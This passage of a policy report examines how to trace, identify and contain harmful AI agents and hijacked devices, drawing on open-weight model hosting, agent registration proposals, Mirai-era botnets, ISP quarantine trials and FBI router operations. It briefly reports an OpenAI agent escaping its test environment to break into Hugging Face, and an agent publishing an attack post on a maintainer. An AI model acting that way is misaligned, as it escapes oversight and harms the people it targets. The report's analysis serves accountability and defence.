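The method puts privacy at risk, since it could unmask the operator of a harmless agent that had annoyed somebody powerful. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept, and keep records for auditors. The provider runs the search internally, so investigators do not see other customers' conversations.

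Even large companies could benefit from such a procedure. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. But it had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible, and the source became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

### When no provider holds the logs

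The tracing method fails if operators run the model themselves, because no provider then has logs to search. The Ollama survey by SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 hosts across 130 countries, which gives some idea of how many machines can do this. Most of them appeared only briefly, and more than a third appeared only once. About 13%, or roughly 23,000 machines, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

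This makes the problem smaller than it looks from the headline number, at least for anyone deciding which owners to contact first. An exposed model server is also not always an agent, and its owner may not be the one using it. SentinelLABS warns that outsiders can send their own requests to an open server and leave the owner to pay for the electricity. If somebody ran an agent this way, tracing the model would lead investigators to the server's owner, who is also a victim.

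The owners are also hard to find. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the hosts, which it describes as anonymous. The share of owners an outsider cannot name must be much higher, because a classified network usually identifies only the internet provider or cloud company, which then has to match the address to a customer. The number of hosts on home connections is uncertain too. One classification put 32% of hosts on telecom networks, a category that includes household internet providers, while a second put 56% there.

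When nobody can contact operators directly, warnings have to come with the software, and those warnings can fail. In February 2026, Ollama's developers fixed a flaw that let strangers read a server's memory, including any keys stored there. The release notes did not describe the new version as a security update, so many operators did not realise they needed it, according to NewMaxx (2026). The security company Cyera published the details in May and estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet.

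SentinelLABS calls the overall pattern a "governance inversion". Regulators usually expect a few large organisations to deploy a technology that draws on many suppliers. With open-weight models, responsibility is spread across thousands of homes and server rooms, but nearly everyone depends on a few model families. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the top three by every count the researchers used, and 48% of hosts used the same compressed file format.

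This concentration gives the developers considerable influence over what people will run next, since they can test a model before releasing it and decide whether to release it at all. But they have less control than "dependence" may suggest, because existing copies of Llama would keep working if Meta withdrew it. Concentration also means a flaw in one popular format could affect a large share of self-hosted agents at once.

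### Recalling an open-weight model

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

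That estimate is based on an analogy. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs apply "years" and "billions" to earlier technologies such as Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They write that replacing an AI model can take months of work and that tracing its copies is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

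DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Neither company had contracted with or paid a Chinese developer, so no sales records show who uses these models. Removing them from a whole economy could plausibly take years, but nobody has measured how long it would take.

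DoorDash and Airbnb are also the easy cases, since they know what they run and a government can order them to stop. The chairs recommend a standard list of the AI models inside a product, which would help companies find models their suppliers had built in but would not reveal what somebody has on a computer at home.

The chairs' security argument is stronger on what the models can do. They cite a September 2026 finding by an American developer that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. No one can recall that model now, but the same would be true of an equally capable American one. The chairs also call for a national effort to build American open-weight models, which could reduce dependence on China but would not make a dangerous release easier to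 undo. Two of the three leading families in the Ollama survey already come from American companies.

### Identifiers and registration

Another approach is to identify the agent itself, whichever model it uses. Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable, and said platforms should have to enforce them. A label saying "this is an AI agent" would have added little in this case. Shambaugh already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent, and Willison thought it obvious from the account's crustacean emoji, but nobody could link the agent to a person.

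An agent's description of itself does not identify its operator. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a log in which an intruding agent calls itself a version of Claude. The intruder might be following instructions from Anthropic, one of Anthropic's customers or somebody else. Technical identifiers can have the same weakness. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique without a central issuer. But if anyone can generate one, an operator whose agent has a bad reputation can generate another.

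Registration would fill this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for a tiered system modelled on corporate law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its purpose, the person or organisation responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. In return, the operator would receive legal protections. These protections give careful operators a reason to register, but they offer less to someone who expects to cause trouble.

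An identifier with expiring permissions could also help to stop an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends non-transferable credentials limited in time and scope. Operators would have to reconfirm them whenever the underlying model changed. MJ Rathbun's operator, who kept switching models, would have had to do this repeatedly. If the issuer refused to renew the credential, every site that checked it could turn the agent away without knowing who ran it.

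American standards work is at an early stage. *Agents of Chaos* notes that in February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose priorities include identity and authorization. *AI Identity*, a survey from April 2026, found no federal law on AI identity and no technical standard that covers the full chain of delegation, in which a person authorizes an agent that may then create others.

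The privacy objection is that operators often have good reasons to stay anonymous. A person who runs an agent may not want every website it visits to learn their legal name. China has built a national system that tries to meet this objection, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system divides the information. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents they run. The State Information Center can link an agent to a coded reference but not to a name. Businesses see neither the person's identity nor this link. To identify an operator, a legal authority has to obtain information from both the ministry and the center.

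This would have suited Shambaugh's case fairly well, because a court could have learned the operator's name without exposing them to an angry crowd. But the protection depends on the state that runs the system. He et al., some of whom work for the institutions that operate it, acknowledge that no mathematical barrier stops a government from compelling both agencies. People who run agents critical of that government would have little reason to trust the system.

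Evasion is harder to deal with. In the Chinese design, each service decides whether to require the credential, so some may still accept unregistered agents. An operator can also register an agent in the name of someone with no real connection to it. And an unregistered agent can pass for a person, since MJ Rathbun used the same command-line tool as human programmers. To keep such agents out reliably, GitHub might have to ask all its users to prove who they are, so people who have never run an agent would also lose some anonymity.

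The direct burden looks smaller. The Chinese system verifies each person once, but the operator has to link each new agent separately, except for sub-agents that share a parent's connection. Linking is little trouble for someone with one agent at home. Small sites and volunteer projects may have more work, since they would have to check credentials and handle mistakes.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes controlling risky actions, so that it matters less who is behind an agent. To deploy new software, for example, an agent would first have to collect signed confirmations from independent services that the code had passed its tests, that reviewers had approved it and that a security scan had found no serious flaws. A separate system would check the signatures and deploy the software only if every condition was met. The agent could not forge the confirmations because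 it would not hold the signing keys.

Matplotlib's rule about human involvement was a simpler version of this approach. Shambaugh could reject MJ Rathbun's code without knowing who ran the agent. But the harm came from a blog post, which needed nobody's approval. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the model covers only actions designated as high-risk, and that collecting confirmations may be too burdensome for routine ones. If the model were extended to blog posts, people would also need permission to publish, unless sites could tell them apart from agents.

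## Cameras and video recorders from Mirai to the botnets of 2026

An internet provider can find the household behind a connection without a registry, because it already bills that household. The best evidence of what providers can do with this information comes from hacked cameras and video recorders. Like many self-hosted agents, these devices run unattended in people's homes, and nobody can repair all of them remotely.

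### How Mirai spread

Mirai was malicious software that appeared in August 2016 and turned home devices into a botnet, a set of hacked devices that one attacker controls. Its operators used it for denial-of-service attacks, in which many devices send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve anyone else. One attack that September, among the largest on record at the time, sent more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second to the website of security journalist Brian Krebs.

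Mirai spread by guessing passwords, so the attackers needed no sophisticated flaw. An infected device tried random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted logins over Telnet, an old system for controlling a machine remotely. When one answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults that owners had never changed. If a login worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began its own search and waited for commands.

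In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked the spread by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Mirai's scans were easy to recognise because a number that is normally random always matched the destination address. Mirai infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The researchers give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but this can describe only part of the first day, because at that pace 11,000 devices would have become 64,500 in a little over three hours. The botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, briefly reached 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

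The researchers could identify the type or maker of a device from only 31.5% of the responses they collected. Most of the devices they identified were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Many came from a handful of manufacturers, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE, so a few companies could have prevented much of the damage by choosing different passwords.

The November peak came from a new version of Mirai that exploited a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage their customers' routers. It caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which soon patched its routers through its update channel. The patch probably explains much of the decline that followed. Many of the other infected devices had no good way to receive a patch.

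By then, Mirai no longer had a single owner. Somebody had published its source code at the end of September, and the researchers later found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, so seizing one group's servers would have left the other 32 running.

### Who pays for an insecure camera

The owner of an infected camera usually has little reason to fix it. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) points out that the camera still records, so the owner is unlikely to notice anything wrong. The maker already has its money. The harm falls on the people the botnet attacks, who neither bought nor sold the camera. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

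Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras without giving each one its own password, which would have cost an extra dollar per camera, and attackers use them to do $500,000 of damage. Spending $100,000 to prevent that would be worthwhile, but a buyer who paid the extra dollar would prevent an average of $5 of damage, all of it to strangers. A rival could leave out the password, charge a dollar less and win the sale. A rule that binds every maker removes that advantage, which is one argument for the password laws that some governments have since passed.

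Owners also bear some of the harm. The operators of recent botnets have sold access to infected devices, so a stranger's crimes may appear to come from the owner's internet address. But this is a small and uncertain risk to someone choosing between two cameras in a shop, and most buyers could not tell which one was safer anyway.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Mirai's successors are much larger. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking attacks by mid-2025. In October 2025, attackers used it to start a variant called Kimwolf, which could infect devices that a home router normally shields from outside connections. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf exploited. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other attackers copied the technique and competed for the same devices.

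In November 2025, Aisuru and Kimwolf produced an attack of 31.4 terabits per second that lasted 35 seconds (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). This was about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. Cameras were no longer the main source; CyberInsider describes the combined botnet as mostly infected Android TV devices. The exact number of devices is unknown, but Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, estimated that Aisuru alone had between one and four million in the third quarter of 2025.

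On March 19, 2026, American authorities seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure used to run the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators the same day. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000.

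The seizure was meant to stop new attacks and infections by cutting the operators off from the devices. The authorities did not announce any repairs to the devices. Repairs would have required changing the devices remotely, which courts have authorised in a few other cases. A camera with a factory password on March 18 therefore still had that password on March 20, and any other attacker could use it.

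Cloudflare's counts of the largest attacks give a rough idea of what happened next.

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|
| First (seizure on March 19) | 130 |
| Second | 805 |
| Third | 251 |

Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the drop in large attacks in the third quarter may reflect the action against the four botnets. This is possible, but the timing fits poorly, because the number of large attacks rose more than sixfold in the quarter immediately after the seizure. Even after the drop, the number was nearly twice as high as in the first quarter.

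Other events could also explain the drop. On May 20, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reports. A separate operation in 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 customers of services that sell attacks, and Cloudflare thinks it may have contributed to a fall in overall attack traffic after April. In the second quarter, many more attackers sent small forged requests to other people's servers, which then sent much larger replies to the victim. These attacks need fewer hacked devices, so the counts in the table do not directly measure botnets.

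The evidence on Aisuru is also unclear. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the network company Arelion attributed about a third of the attack traffic on its backbone to Aisuru. That report came out in July, but some of the traffic may date from before the seizure. *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that police action had an effect, but that very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers had made attacks more intense.

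It is clearer that attackers kept finding devices to infect. In August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described a botnet built on Mirai that uses infected devices to relay other people's traffic. In the third quarter, ten years after the original Mirai appeared, software that Cloudflare classed as Mirai accounted for 46.5% of the traffic the company blocked in flooding attacks.

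Some devices are compromised before anyone buys them. On November 2, Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the boxes came with malicious software that secretly rented out their owners' internet connections. Changing the password would not help, and owners could hardly trust an update from whoever had supplied the software.

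### What happens when a provider quarantines a customer

After a server seizure stops one group of attackers, cleaning up the infected devices leaves fewer for the next group. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested whether internet providers could get their customers to clean up their devices. More than 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses they found worldwide were on consumer broadband networks. They worked with a European provider that had several million customers and received daily reports of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks hacked machines.

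The provider put infected customers in a "walled garden", a restricted network with access to only 41 domains, including webmail, online banking and antivirus tools. Browsing elsewhere led to a page about the infection. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done about the infection, unless they had been quarantined repeatedly within 30 days. They could also ask staff for help or wait 30 days for automatic release.

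The study covered 220 customers in two stages. From June to October 2017, the researchers observed 97 customers whom the provider quarantined with its standard message. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned another 123 to quarantine with a clearer message, an email with no quarantine, or no notice for 14 days. They also followed customers on two of the provider's other networks, neither of which sent notices about these infections.

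| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer message (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, standard message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

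The researchers counted a customer as clean only if their monitors detected no sign of infection for another 21 days. Email made no detectable difference, and only half of the recipients they interviewed remembered getting it. The clearer wording of the quarantine notice also had no statistically detectable effect.

Of the quarantined customers, 92% recovered, but most of them would probably have recovered anyway. The fairest comparison is with the control group, which received no notice and had a 74% recovery rate. After two weeks, about 3 of 40 quarantined customers were still infected, against about 11 of 43 in the control group. The difference is statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because the groups were small. Quarantine also stops a device from attacking anyone while its owner works out what to do, a benefit the table does not show.

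So many people recovered without help partly because restarting a device removes Mirai, which deletes its own file after installation and runs only in memory. About 37% of infections in the control group disappeared within an hour. Recovery was slower on the business network, perhaps because companies leave their equipment running.

A restart does not change the password, though. The researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and confirmed that Mirai had stopped running. When they reconnected the devices to the internet, six were infected again within an hour, one of them in under two minutes. The seventh stayed clean for 48 hours, apparently because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

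Customers' devices did much better than the laboratory devices. Only 5 of the 97 customers in the first stage showed signs of infection again in the next five months. The researchers speculate that some customers kept the device unplugged or reset their router in a way that blocked outside connections. But most people in the control group also stayed clean for at least three weeks, even though nobody had told them to do anything. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for this.

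Of the 60 interviewees who remembered reading the notice, only one mentioned updating a device's software, while 22 had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset something. About a third of quarantined customers told the provider they had run a virus scanner, which would not remove an infection from a camera. Most of them still got rid of the infection, often by unplugging devices.

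*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Turcios Rodriguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial of whether customers follow the instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 177 customers with Mirai-type infections to quarantine, email or no immediate notice. Only 24% of the notified customers completed all five steps in the notice, although 92% did at least one. Following the advice raised the chance of a successful cleanup by 32%, while competing malware cut it by 54%. Competition between botnets for the same devices, as in 2026, could therefore make quarantine less effective than it was in 2017.

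### Why few providers do it

Quarantine costs the provider money, and most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Half of the quarantined customers in Çetin's study called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got only an email. In the first stage, 18 of the 97 customers said they could not work because of the quarantine, and 5 threatened to cancel their contracts. Some were running small businesses on a home connection. Winning a new customer is expensive, so even a few cancellations could discourage a provider from using quarantine.

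The provider is therefore in much the same position as the camera's maker. At the time of the study, only a fraction of providers had a walled garden. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks, perhaps through a legal duty of care. Despite the complaints, 17 of the 76 people interviewed said they were satisfied with how the provider had handled the problem.

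Noroozian and colleagues followed 342 internet providers in 83 countries from 2016 to 2020 and found that infections could vary a thousandfold between providers with similar numbers of customers. Blocking the connections that Mirai used to spread had no significant effect. But the quarter of providers that had most reduced other malware on home devices had 48% fewer Mirai infections than the quarter that had reduced it least. The study was observational, so something else about those providers may explain the difference. The result is consistent with the trials, in which following up on individual infections worked.

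### From cameras to agents

An internet provider could quarantine a household with a dangerous agent in the same way, but it would first have to identify the agent as dangerous. Mirai's scans had a signature that almost no other traffic shares. An agent like MJ Rathbun sends encrypted traffic to GitHub and to a model provider, which looks much like the traffic of a programmer at work. The internet provider would have to rely on a complaint from a company that could see what the agent was doing. A hijacked agent would be easier to spot if the attacker used its machine to scan or flood other computers, as with any other machine in a botnet.

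Providers could instead search for exposed agents running outdated versions and warn their owners, though the trials suggest that an email would achieve little. Quarantine might work better, but cutting off a household is harder to justify when its agent has not harmed anyone than when its camera is attacking a website.

Another difference is that owners want their agents to keep running. Many customers solved the problem by unplugging the camera, which they could live without for a while. Someone who relies on an agent for email and scheduling would lose more, which might be a good reason to update it promptly. But an operator who likes what the agent is doing could fill in the release form and keep running it unchanged, or connect through a phone. The provider in Çetin's study could not check whether customers had fixed the problem. It learned that they hadn't only if Shadowserver reported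 them again.

Restarting an agent would not help much either, because a malicious skill is stored on disk and would still be there afterwards. The 74% who recovered without notice are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with agents.

In other ways, agents should be easier to fix. The provider could not tell customers which of their devices had Mirai, but an agent's owner usually knows which computer it runs on and can update OpenClaw with one command. Agent owners also have more to lose than camera owners, because an intruder can read their messages and copy their keys. That weakens the externality argument but does not eliminate it. Many OpenClaw installations stayed open to takeover after the January fix, even though their owners were the most obvious victims.

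The list of permitted sites might have to include GitHub so that a quarantined owner could install an update, but GitHub is also where MJ Rathbun published its attack. The provider could allow only downloads, but encryption would make that hard to enforce.

Home internet providers would also reach a smaller share of agents than of cameras, if agents are hosted in similar places to Ollama. SentinelLABS's estimates of the share of exposed Ollama hosts on telecom networks ranged from about a third to just over half, compared with 87% of Mirai infections on consumer broadband. Many of the other Ollama hosts run on rented servers, which the hosting company would have to isolate. That should be less disruptive, because a hosting company can disconnect one server without cutting off everyone else in the operator's home.

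## Home routers reset by court order

Quarantine leaves the repair to the customer. In April 2026, the FBI announced that it had changed the settings on home and small-office routers across the United States without asking their owners first. A federal court had approved the operation. An outsider would need the same kind of remote intervention to repair an agent whose operator does nothing.

### Why routers stay unpatched

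The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, a sworn statement to a federal court in Houston, concerns the KV Botnet, a set of hacked routers that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to hide where their attacks came from. Restarting one of these routers removed the malicious software, but the hackers could then infect it again. The FBI explained that some routers run for long periods without a restart and that the owners typically did not know anything was wrong.

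Updating can also be a lot to ask of someone whose internet connection seems fine. In April 2026, the Justice Department advised owners of TP-Link routers to go to the company's website, find their model in the download center, check that they had the latest firmware (the software built into the device) and look up whether the model had reached its end of life.

Many owners have no update to install. The KV Botnet routers, for example, were past their end of life, so their makers no longer issued security updates. In the formula for how a flaw lingers, these routers count as part of the share that never updates, however careful their owners are. Other break-ins don't involve missing patches. In a 2024 case, criminals got into Ubiquiti routers that still had publicly known default passwords, according to the Justice Department.

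### Operation Masquerade

The hackers in the 2026 case belonged to a unit of Russian military intelligence (the GRU) known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. Since at least 2024, they had used known flaws to steal the login details of thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide. They then changed the routers' settings for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses.

The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) explains that laptops and phones copied the new settings from the router and began sending their DNS requests to GRU servers. An automated filter picked out the requests that interested the GRU. For selected targets, the servers returned false addresses for services such as Outlook's webmail, which put the GRU between the victim and the real site. The victim's browser showed a certificate warning, but anyone who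 clicked past it exposed their passwords and emails.

Hardly any owner could have noticed this. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, said in CyberScoop's *Inside the FBI’s router takedown that cut off APT28’s ‘tremendous access’* that the hackers used the router's own functions and installed no malware, so security software on the household's computers had nothing to detect. By December 2025, the campaign had hit more than 18,000 routers, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. Most were past their end of life or unpatched.

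The FBI wrote commands for the affected routers in the United States and tested these commands on TP-Link hardware and firmware with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A federal court in Pennsylvania authorized the FBI to use them. iTnews reports that the FBI got into the routers the same way the GRU had.

The commands collected evidence of what the GRU had done on each router. They also removed the GRU's DNS servers from the router's settings, so the router went back to using the internet provider's servers. Finally, they blocked the GRU's original way in. The Justice Department says the operation did not collect the content of anyone's communications or affect the routers' normal functions. The FBI worked with internet providers to notify the owners, who could undo the changes with the router's reset button or on its settings page.

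iTnews describes this as patching thousands of routers, which goes further than the official announcement. The Justice Department mentions routers in more than 23 states but gives no total. It describes changes to settings and tells owners to install the latest firmware themselves, so the underlying flaw probably remained on routers whose owners did nothing. If so, an owner who later pressed the reset button for some unrelated reason could let the hackers back in without realising it.

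### A public warning and a free repair tool

The FBI could have just warned people. An operation in 2022 gives some idea of how well that would have worked.

Cyclops Blink was a GRU botnet made up of thousands of firewalls and other network devices from WatchGuard and ASUS. On February 23, 2022, American and British agencies published a warning about it, and WatchGuard released a free tool that day to detect and remove the infection. ASUS later published its own guidance. The Justice Department reported that these efforts cleaned up thousands of devices, but that most of the botnet's devices were still infected by mid-March.

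If all the owners would have cleaned up their devices eventually, that means a half-life of more than about 20 days. If some were never going to act, the others may have acted faster. Either way, owners responded slowly to a warning about Russian military intelligence, especially given that many of the devices were meant to protect a network.

The FBI obtained a warrant on March 18 and did much less to owners' devices than it later did in Operation Masquerade. In Cyclops Blink, a small number of hacked devices passed the GRU's commands to thousands of others. The FBI copied and removed the malware only from the devices that passed on commands, and closed the ports through which the GRU managed them. It recorded those devices' serial numbers and collected nothing else from their owners' networks. The other devices stayed infected, but the GRU could no longer control them through the devices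 the FBI had cleaned.

Just shutting down the GRU's DNS servers would have been riskier in 2026, because the routers would have kept sending requests to servers that no longer answered, and many households could have lost internet access. Changing the settings on each router avoided this.

### The operations since 2018

Leatherman counts Operation Masquerade among four operations against Russian government hackers, the first of which targeted the VPNFilter botnet in 2018. Over that time, he says, the FBI moved from seizing the hackers' domains to removing their tools from routers and locking the hackers out. Other such operations have targeted Chinese hackers and ordinary criminals.

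| When | Operation | What the FBI did | Owners' machines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | VPNFilter | Seized a domain used to communicate with hacked routers | None through the seizure |
| 2021 | Microsoft Exchange | Deleted hackers' remote-access code from email servers | Servers whose owners had not removed it |
| March 2022 | Cyclops Blink | Removed malware and closed ports | The command layer only |
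| 2023 | Snake | Sought to disable Russian spying software permanently | Eight identified computers |
| Announced January 2024 | KV Botnet | Deleted malware and blocked reinfection until the next restart | Hundreds of routers |
| January 2024 | Dying Ember | Deleted malicious files and blocked remote management | Hundreds of routers |
| From August 2024 | PlugX | Sent the malware a command to delete itself | Computers at thousands of internet addresses |
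| Announced April 2026 | Masquerade | Reset DNS settings and blocked the way in | No total published |
| Announced November 2026 | Gootloader | Removed malware and seized domains | More than 100 servers |

The Snake operation was unusually narrow. Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* lists each of the eight computers by city, whereas in most of the other cases the warrant described a type of infected device and the FBI identified the matching devices during the operation. The FBI had learned how to control the Snake malware partly by examining infected machines with their owners' consent.

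Gootloader is the closest of these to a self-hosted agent on a rented server, because the infected systems included websites running WordPress, which anyone can copy and install. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that it had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Criminals had used it in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million. The FBI and its partners removed it from the servers, while Shadowserver worked with internet providers to identify other infected systems and notify their owners.

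### What the warrant allows

Most of these operations rely on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Before 2016, a judge could normally authorize a search only within their own district. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) recounts the Justice Department's complaint that a large botnet might require action in all 94 federal districts, and that nobody could coordinate 94 warrants at once. In *Ensuring Botnets Are Not Too Big to Investigate*, the department added that freeing a computer might first require identifying its version of the malware, which might itself need a warrant.

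The amended rule lets one judge authorize remote searches across the country if the investigation concerns the crime of damaging computers without authorization and the damaged computers are in at least five districts. "Damage" covers any impairment to the integrity of a system, so installing malware on a router is enough. The government must also show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime or something used to commit one.

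The rule authorizes investigators to seize or copy information, and does not mention repairs. In the KV Botnet case, the FBI argued that hackers had turned the routers into instruments of crime, which the government may seize. It could have collected the routers from people's homes, but proposed to "seize" them remotely by deleting the malware and blocking the hackers' connections.

Some legal scholars thought this was more caution than the law required. A 2015 law-journal note, whose abstract appears on PogoWasRight, argued that people have no ownership interest in malware on their computers, so removing it is not necessarily a search or seizure. But *Government Hacking*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that government hacking is always a search. The committee that drafted the amendment left such questions open. According to its note in *Proposed Amendment Rule 41*, the courts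 would have to decide how specifically a warrant for a remote search must describe its targets.

### Objections to the router operations

Timothy Edgar, a former privacy official on the US National Security Staff, makes the fullest case against these warrants, although he approves of what the FBI has done with them so far. In *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (2024), he argues that a criminal warrant is the wrong tool because the device owners are innocent, the hackers will almost certainly never face trial, and the real purpose is to remove a threat. A judge who finds probable cause must issue the warrant and has no duty to ask whether the operation will work or what might go wrong.

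The owners also don't consent. The FBI replies that the US Supreme Court has long allowed warrants to search the property of people who aren't suspects. That answers the legal question, but it doesn't explain why the owner should have no say. A better answer is that almost everyone would want Russian intelligence off their router, and the few who wouldn't can reverse the changes.

On privacy, the FBI says it collected only technical details from the KV Botnet, such as the addresses and port numbers that infected routers used to contact each other. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because the published affidavit omits parts of the commands. *Government Hacking* reviewed unsealed court filings on police hacking in general and found that the government followed procedural rules inconsistently. Edgar would require a technical audit after each operation, with a report to the court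 on its results and any mistakes.

Edgar knows of no harm from any of the operations, and the FBI tested its commands on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had found in the KV Botnet. But the same agency designs the commands, tests them and tells the judge they are safe. Edgar suggests that courts should be able to consult independent technical experts, which seems a small burden given that a failed operation could disconnect hundreds of households.

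The KV Botnet was worldwide, but the FBI deleted the malware only from routers in the United States. This respects other countries' authority over their own territory, but it leaves the hackers with part of their network, and Edgar warns that a botnet can regrow from what remains. The FBI also identifies American machines by their internet addresses, which are an imperfect guide to location.

Owners may learn about the operation long afterwards. In the KV Botnet case, the FBI asked to delay notice for up to 60 days, because hackers who heard about the operation could destroy evidence or change their malware. That is a good reason for some delay. To notify owners, the FBI publishes an announcement and asks internet providers to pass a message to their customers. If these messages work no better than the infection emails in Çetin's trial, many owners will never know that the government changed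 their router.

Edgar worries most about how this power could expand. If the government can delete code because criminals use it, he asks, what would stop it from deleting file-sharing programs, or encrypted messaging apps if Congress restricted them? The present rule would not allow this on its own, because it requires a computer that someone has damaged without authorization, but the committee that writes the rules could amend it again. According to CyberScoop, the 2016 amendment took three years and involved written comments and public testimony, so people would probably notice a further expansion. Edgar would still prefer that Congress pass a law allowing these operations only where voluntary efforts had failed and only on devices hijacked from innocent owners. The law would also prohibit interfering with a device's legitimate functions or copying other data.

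Edgar cites the 2011 effort against the Coreflood botnet, in which the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected machines and the providers sent their customers warnings and repair tools. The number of infected American machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. For Edgar, the machines that remained infected show the limits of voluntary cleanup. But the drop also shows that asking owners to clean their machines first can greatly reduce the number the government has to enter.

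### France, Japan and the vigilantes

PlugX is malicious software that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to steal files from Windows computers. A French law enforcement agency made the key contribution to the operation against it by gaining access to the server that controlled one version. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, at least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted that server since September 2023.

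PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Whenever an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French agency could ask for its address and, if it was in the United States, send the command. The malware then erased its files and the settings that restarted it whenever the computer was switched on. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and in December 2024 the FBI applied for its ninth because infected computers were still contacting the server.

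Whoever controlled the server could reach infected computers in many countries, but the FBI asked an American judge for permission to clean the American ones. Having each country clean its own computers is a reasonable way to divide the work, although computers in countries that don't take part will stay infected. The method also depended on the hackers having built central control into their malware. OpenClaw has no central control, so the police have no server to take over.

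Japan has used a gentler method that leaves the devices unchanged. Since 2019, a state research institute has tried common passwords on devices across the country and asked internet providers to warn the owners of those it could enter. The government still logs in to private equipment without permission, and the warnings work only if owners act on them, which the Cyclops Blink case suggests many will not do quickly.

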